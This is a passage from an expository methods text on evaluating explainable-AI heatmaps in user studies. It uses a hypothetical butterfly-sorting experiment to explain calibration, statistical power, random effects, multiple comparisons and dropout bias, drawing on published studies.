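| Heatmaps, surer | 100%, 80% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Heatmaps, less sure | 80%, 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

If an explanation makes people more confident but their groups are no purer, that usually counts against it. They feel that they understand the difference between the species but can't see it any better, and their confidence gives them less reason to look again or ask an expert. Something similar happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions with a model's help. Adding explanations to the model's answers raised people's confidence significantly (p = 0.010), but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

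Lower confidence with equal purity can count in an explanation's favor. A heatmap might show that the model separated two butterflies by a faint shadow, and a participant who had been 90% sure of the pair would be right to have doubts. This applies only to people who were overconfident. Someone who gets nine pairs out of ten right and lowers their confidence from 90% to 70% worsens their Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. The high-literacy participants in the hotel study may have been in this position, since at least half of their hard searches already had a perfect score. We can't tell from their confidence ratings, because a 4 on the 1-to-5 scale doesn't correspond to a known accuracy.

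Confidence can also shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features*, Zhang, Sauerland and colleagues (2025) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, people who compared a full face with a picture of just a mouth were right 78% of the time and rated their confidence at 62 out of 100. When they compared a full face with a masked face that left only the mouth visible, accuracy fell to 64% but confidence rose to 67, even though the mask added no useful information. A heatmap laid over a butterfly could also make people more confident without helping them, so the placebo group in a clustering study should rate its confidence too.

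Explanations may have little effect on calibration. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured calibration by how steeply accuracy rose with confidence. The slope differed between the study's two datasets, which contained tables of data instead of images, but the researchers found no evidence that the type of explanation changed it much.

Label leakage complicates all of these comparisons. Someone who matches butterflies by the color of their heatmaps can be very sure and nearly always right, and so will look well calibrated. Testing people on pairs of new photographs without heatmaps would expose this. Those who knew they had been relying on the heatmaps should say that they are guessing. If people still report 90% confidence while their accuracy drops to about 50%, the heatmaps have left them wrongly believing that they can tell the species apart.

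## What a study with few participants can show

Many of the experiments described so far had ten to forty people in each group, and a first clustering study may well be smaller. Suppose ten people each sort two sets of twelve butterflies, one with heatmaps and one without, dividing each set into two groups of six. Half start with the heatmaps. In each set, the model predicts six monarchs and six viceroys. Average purity against those predictions is 0.67 without heatmaps and 0.80 with them. Two people improve by 0.33, five improve by 0.17, two stay the same and one gets worse by 0.17.

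### How precise ten people are

The average gain is 0.13, or 1.6 butterflies out of twelve, and the standard deviation of the ten gains is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is

mean gain ± 2.26 × 0.15/√10 = 0.13 ± 0.11

where 2.26 is the standard multiplier for a sample of ten. The true average gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.24, which is to say from a third of a butterfly to almost three.

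Much of this uncertainty comes from the small number of images. If someone sorted both sets at random, the difference between their two purities would also have a standard deviation of 0.15. If each person sorted three sets in each condition, the standard deviation would fall to 0.09, so more sorting per person can partly make up for having few participants.

A sign test is simpler and counts only how many people improved. If heatmaps made no difference, anyone whose score changed would be equally likely to go up or down. The chance that all five people in a study change in the same direction would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so a two-sided sign test with five people cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. For six people, the chance is 0.031. In the invented study, seven of the eight people whose scores changed improved, which gives a p-value of 0.07.

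The t-test, which uses the same calculation as the interval above, gives a p-value of 0.02 for the same data. It uses the size of each gain but assumes that gains follow a bell-shaped curve, and ten people are too few to check that. When two reasonable tests give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, the evidence is borderline.

### How many people a study needs

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They express the effect size as d. In a paired design, where everyone sorts in both conditions, d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect, which in the invented study would be a gain of 0.075, or about one butterfly in twelve.

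The number of people needed for 80% power is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

plus two or so because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. For a medium effect, this comes to about 34 people. If different people sort with and without heatmaps, each group needs about 64, or 128 in total. The comparison slightly flatters the paired design, because d in the unpaired design uses the spread of people's scores instead of the spread of their gains. If a person's two scores were unrelated, the paired design would need about 65 people to detect the same gain in purity, which is still only half as many.

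A study with ten people has a 29% chance of detecting a medium effect. For 80% power, the true gain would have to be about 0.15, or nearly two butterflies. Ten people per group were enough in the DIFFusion butterfly experiment because the gain there was about 1.5 standard deviations.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests an effect size of 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology. Detecting it takes over 50 people even in a simple paired comparison. Some recent studies of explanations do calculate the sample they need in advance. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed 318 people in six groups to detect a medium effect, and recruited 320. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies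 with 16 or fewer participants, and only six of them acknowledged sample size as a limitation.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers do find. Suppose that heatmaps really raise purity by 0.05. With ten people and a standard deviation of 0.15, a gain has to be at least 0.11 to be significant, more than twice the true value. About one study in six would find a gain that large by luck. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see those studies and conclude that heatmaps help far more than they do. The gain of 0.13 in the invented study may be exaggerated for the same reason, and a larger replication would probably find a smaller gain.

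### Why twelve placements are not twelve observations

The ten people placed 240 butterflies, but each person's placements depend on each other, so they can't be treated as 240 separate pieces of evidence. Someone who notices the line on the hind wing can use it to place all twelve butterflies correctly. The groups also have to be the same size, so anyone who puts a viceroy with the monarchs must also put a monarch with the viceroys.

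Suppose instead that three of the ten people spot the line with the heatmaps and go from 0.50 to 1.00, while the other seven stay at 0.67. The number of butterflies placed in agreement with the model rises from 74 to 92 out of 120. A test that treats every placement as independent gives a p-value of 0.01. A t-test on the ten gains gives 0.08, and a sign test gives 0.25, because only three people changed. The first test doesn't fit this study, because it treats the 240 placements as if each came from a different person.

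A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If each person makes m placements, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them being right, then N placements are worth about

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twelve placements per person and a correlation of 0.5, the 120 placements in one condition are worth about 18.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (Liu and Arık, 2020), a program did the clustering, and 18 people chose which of 12 training images looked most like a test image. The 12 included three images from each of four sources. Over 316 trials, people chose an image found by the paper's new method 130 times, one from the same detailed class as the test image 117 times, one found by a simpler similarity measure 56 times, and one that shared only the broad predicted class 13 times. Liu and Arık don't break these totals down by person.

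The paper concludes that its method outperformed even the images from the same detailed class. But a split of 130 to 117 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), even if every trial were independent. The lead over the simpler measure is much larger and probably real, though a few people who did many trials could have inflated it.

Accounting for the dependence among one participant's responses makes significant results harder to get. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined studies in which people rate many items. P-values rose when the analysis included each rater's behavior across items. In one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

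### Why one set of images is not enough

Even with a thousand participants, a study of monarch and viceroy butterflies could show only that heatmaps help people separate those two species. Clark made this argument about words in 1973. Psychologists were testing a few words on many people and drawing conclusions about language, although different words might have given a different result. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives can be at least ten times as common as intended, or at least 50% instead of 5%.

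*Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation* (DeBruine and Barr, 2021) gives the example of testing whether people born on even-numbered days have more trustworthy faces. In any small sample of faces, one group will look slightly more trustworthy by chance. Recruiting more people to rate the same faces measures that chance difference more precisely, until it becomes statistically significant.

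Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that the same problem can substantially bias experiments with pictures of people. Their solution is to treat both the participants and the pictures as samples. If the true gain varies between people with standard deviation σₚ and between pairs of species with standard deviation σₛ, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

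√(σₚ²/n + σₛ²/k)

for n people and k pairs of species. Adding people reduces only the first term.

In the invented study, the standard deviation between people is 0.15, and we can assume that the standard deviation between pairs of species is 0.10. With ten people and one pair, the standard error for butterflies in general is 0.11. Increasing the number of people to a hundred only reduces it to 0.10, while having the ten people each sort five different pairs reduces it to 0.065. A researcher with one pair couldn't detect the variation between pairs, because measuring it takes at least two pairs, and many more to measure it well.

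*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested analysts on 97 images before and after training, and the change in accuracy varied across images by more than chance would explain. A study with only twelve of those images could have found a much larger or smaller benefit, depending on which twelve.

The clearest figures come from *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people agree with an automatic score for how well a feature in one neural network matches a feature in another. Participants saw images that strongly activated the first feature, then chose between two sets of images from the second network, one of which belonged to the supposed match. Across 2,063 choices, eight volunteers picked the supposed match 66.5% of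 the time when the score was high, 58.6% when it was low, and 51.7% for networks not trained to match.

The analysis allowed for differences between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.195 in log-odds, and between features, with a standard deviation of 1.566. If an average person has a 50% chance on an average feature, someone one standard deviation better has a 55% chance on it, while the average person has an 83% chance on a feature one standard deviation easier. Having only eight participants therefore limited the study less than it might seem, and the study was informative because it tested many features. But the volunteers were colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so they may have been unusually alike. People also probably differ more when the task depends on spotting one small detail, as it does with butterflies.

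### Analyses that allow for both

The usual way to treat people and images as samples is a mixed-effects model. For a clustering study in which everyone sorts several pairs of species, it could be

score = (β₀ + aₚ + bₛ) + (β₁ + cₚ + dₛ)h + error

where h is 1 with heatmaps and 0 without. The average gain is β₁. The terms aₚ and bₛ allow some people to be better sorters and some species to be easier. The terms cₚ and dₛ, called random slopes, allow the heatmaps to help some people more than others and to work better on some species.

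Researchers often leave out the random slopes, which assumes that heatmaps help everyone equally. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that this can inflate false positives "catastrophically." But effects can differ widely between people. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations of AI visualizations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49 between people. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people felt they understood less with the explanation. People who gave low ratings without it gained the most.

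A model with this many terms needs more data than ten people and one pair of species can provide. A permutation test requires less. If heatmaps made no difference, it wouldn't matter which of a person's two scores came from the heatmap condition, so the researchers swap the two scores for every possible combination of people and recompute the average gain each time. In the invented study, 56 of the 1,024 combinations give an average change at least as large as the observed one in either direction, so p = 0.055. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can't show whether heatmaps would help with other species.

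Bootstrapping estimates the interval by drawing new samples from the data, with repeats allowed. Researchers should draw whole participants, keeping all of each person's answers together, as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* did with its 14 answers per participant. They should also draw whole image sets if they want to generalize beyond the ones they used. With only ten people, a simple bootstrap would give an interval that is somewhat too narrow, about ±0.09 here instead of ±0.11.

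### Practice and many comparisons

Suppose practice adds 0.10 to purity on the second sort. If seven of the ten people happened to get the heatmaps second, practice alone would produce an apparent gain of 0.04. Counterbalancing removes this bias but leaves some noise, since practice still raises the gain for half the people and lowers it for the rest. The standard deviation of the gain rises from 0.15 to about 0.18 unless the analysis accounts for the order of the two sorts.

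*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a counterbalanced design with 38 volunteers. Participants looked at sets of ten images that strongly activated one of a network's internal concepts and rated how interpretable the concept was, from 1 to 5, rather than sorting the images. The researchers sampled 200 concepts at random and made two versions of each set, with and without highlights on the relevant regions. They divided these and 60 baseline sets among ten groups of participants, so that everybody saw both kinds of display but nobody saw the same concept twice. Sampling so many concepts at random supports general claims much better than hand-picking a few examples would.

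With 38 people in ten groups, each version of a concept got only about four ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that ratings of concepts from the network's early layers rose by about half a point on average with highlights, but the chart covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them. Some of those scored low because they got harsh raters, and would have scored higher with new raters even without highlights. The paper also displays the four early concepts that improved most, by up to 3 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest increase among 100 concepts would be about 1.8 points by chance. The highlights may well have helped with these four, but probably by less than the reported increases.

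Researchers can score the groups in a clustering study in many ways, and each added measure is another chance of a false positive. With ten independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance is lower when the measures are related, but still well above 5%. The simplest protection is to name one main measure before collecting any data and to describe everything else as exploratory.

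### When more people quit in one condition

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a study, but they can become less comparable if people leave. Lee and Wagstaff (2019), in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, asked people to look at 20 images one after another and say whether each contained something new. Half of the people also saw two computer-generated pictures with each image, one showing the content the model had already learned and one showing what was new to it. Of the people who started the survey without explanations, 80% finished, compared with 61% of those who started it with explanations. Those who finished with explanations also tended to be more educated than those who finished without them.

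Dropout like this could make heatmaps seem to help when they don't. In a hypothetical study, each condition has 100 people, half of them patient sorters who average a purity of 0.90 and half impatient ones who average 0.60, and heatmaps change nobody's score. If only impatient people quit, and completion rates match those in Lee and Wagstaff's survey, average purity among those who finish is 0.79 without heatmaps and 0.85 with them. This false gain of 0.06 is almost as large as the medium effect that takes 34 people to detect.

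Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that online experiments often have this problem. In one of their examples, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of the people who had to justify their views on gun control quit. Most of those who quit opposed gun control, so the group seemed to become more supportive of it. Nobody quit the group that had no writing to do. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions, one of which stressed the importance of not leaving partway through.

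In a clustering study, researchers could have everyone practice with heatmaps before assigning them to a condition, so that people who find heatmaps tiresome quit before assignment. A paired design also helps, because the data of anyone who quits is dropped from both conditions. Either way, researchers should report how many people started and finished each condition, and check whether the conclusion still holds if everyone who quit is assumed to have scored at chance level.

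Lee and Wagstaff's survey had 280 complete responses but still had the other problems. People answered "Not sure" 30 times out of 2,420 with explanations and 9 times out of 3,180 without. The reported p-value of 0.00003 was calculated as if all 5,600 answers were independent, but two indecisive people could have given all 30 "Not sure" answers. The researchers also compared the two groups on each of the 20 images. People with explanations were more likely to call three of the images new and less likely to call three others new. Chance alone would produce an average of one such difference in 20 tests, so six is more than expected, but it is hard to know which of the six are real.

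### What ten people are good for

A small study can find a large effect. If heatmaps took nearly everyone from guessing to a perfect sort, ten people would be more than enough to detect it, and a designer of a teaching tool would hope for an effect that large. A nonsignificant result from ten people is much less informative. If the average gain had been 0.03, the interval would have run from −0.08 to 0.14, so the heatmaps could have been harmful or very useful.

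Small studies are also good at exposing faults in the task. If an instruction confuses one person in five, there is an 89% chance that it will confuse at least one of ten participants. Ten people are usually enough to discover that the butterflies are too easy to separate or that nobody can see the line on a phone screen. It makes sense to fix these problems before paying for a larger sample.

Even a few written reasons can reveal label leakage, since it takes only one participant who reports grouping the redder heatmaps together to show that it happens. But if none of ten participants mentions doing this, as many as a quarter of all people could still be doing it.

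A pilot is less useful for deciding how many people the main study needs. The standard deviation of 0.15 comes from only ten gains, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.27. To detect a gain of 0.075, the main study would need fewer than 20 people if the true value is 0.10 and more than 100 if it is 0.27. Researchers who have the resources should plan for a value toward the upper end of that range.
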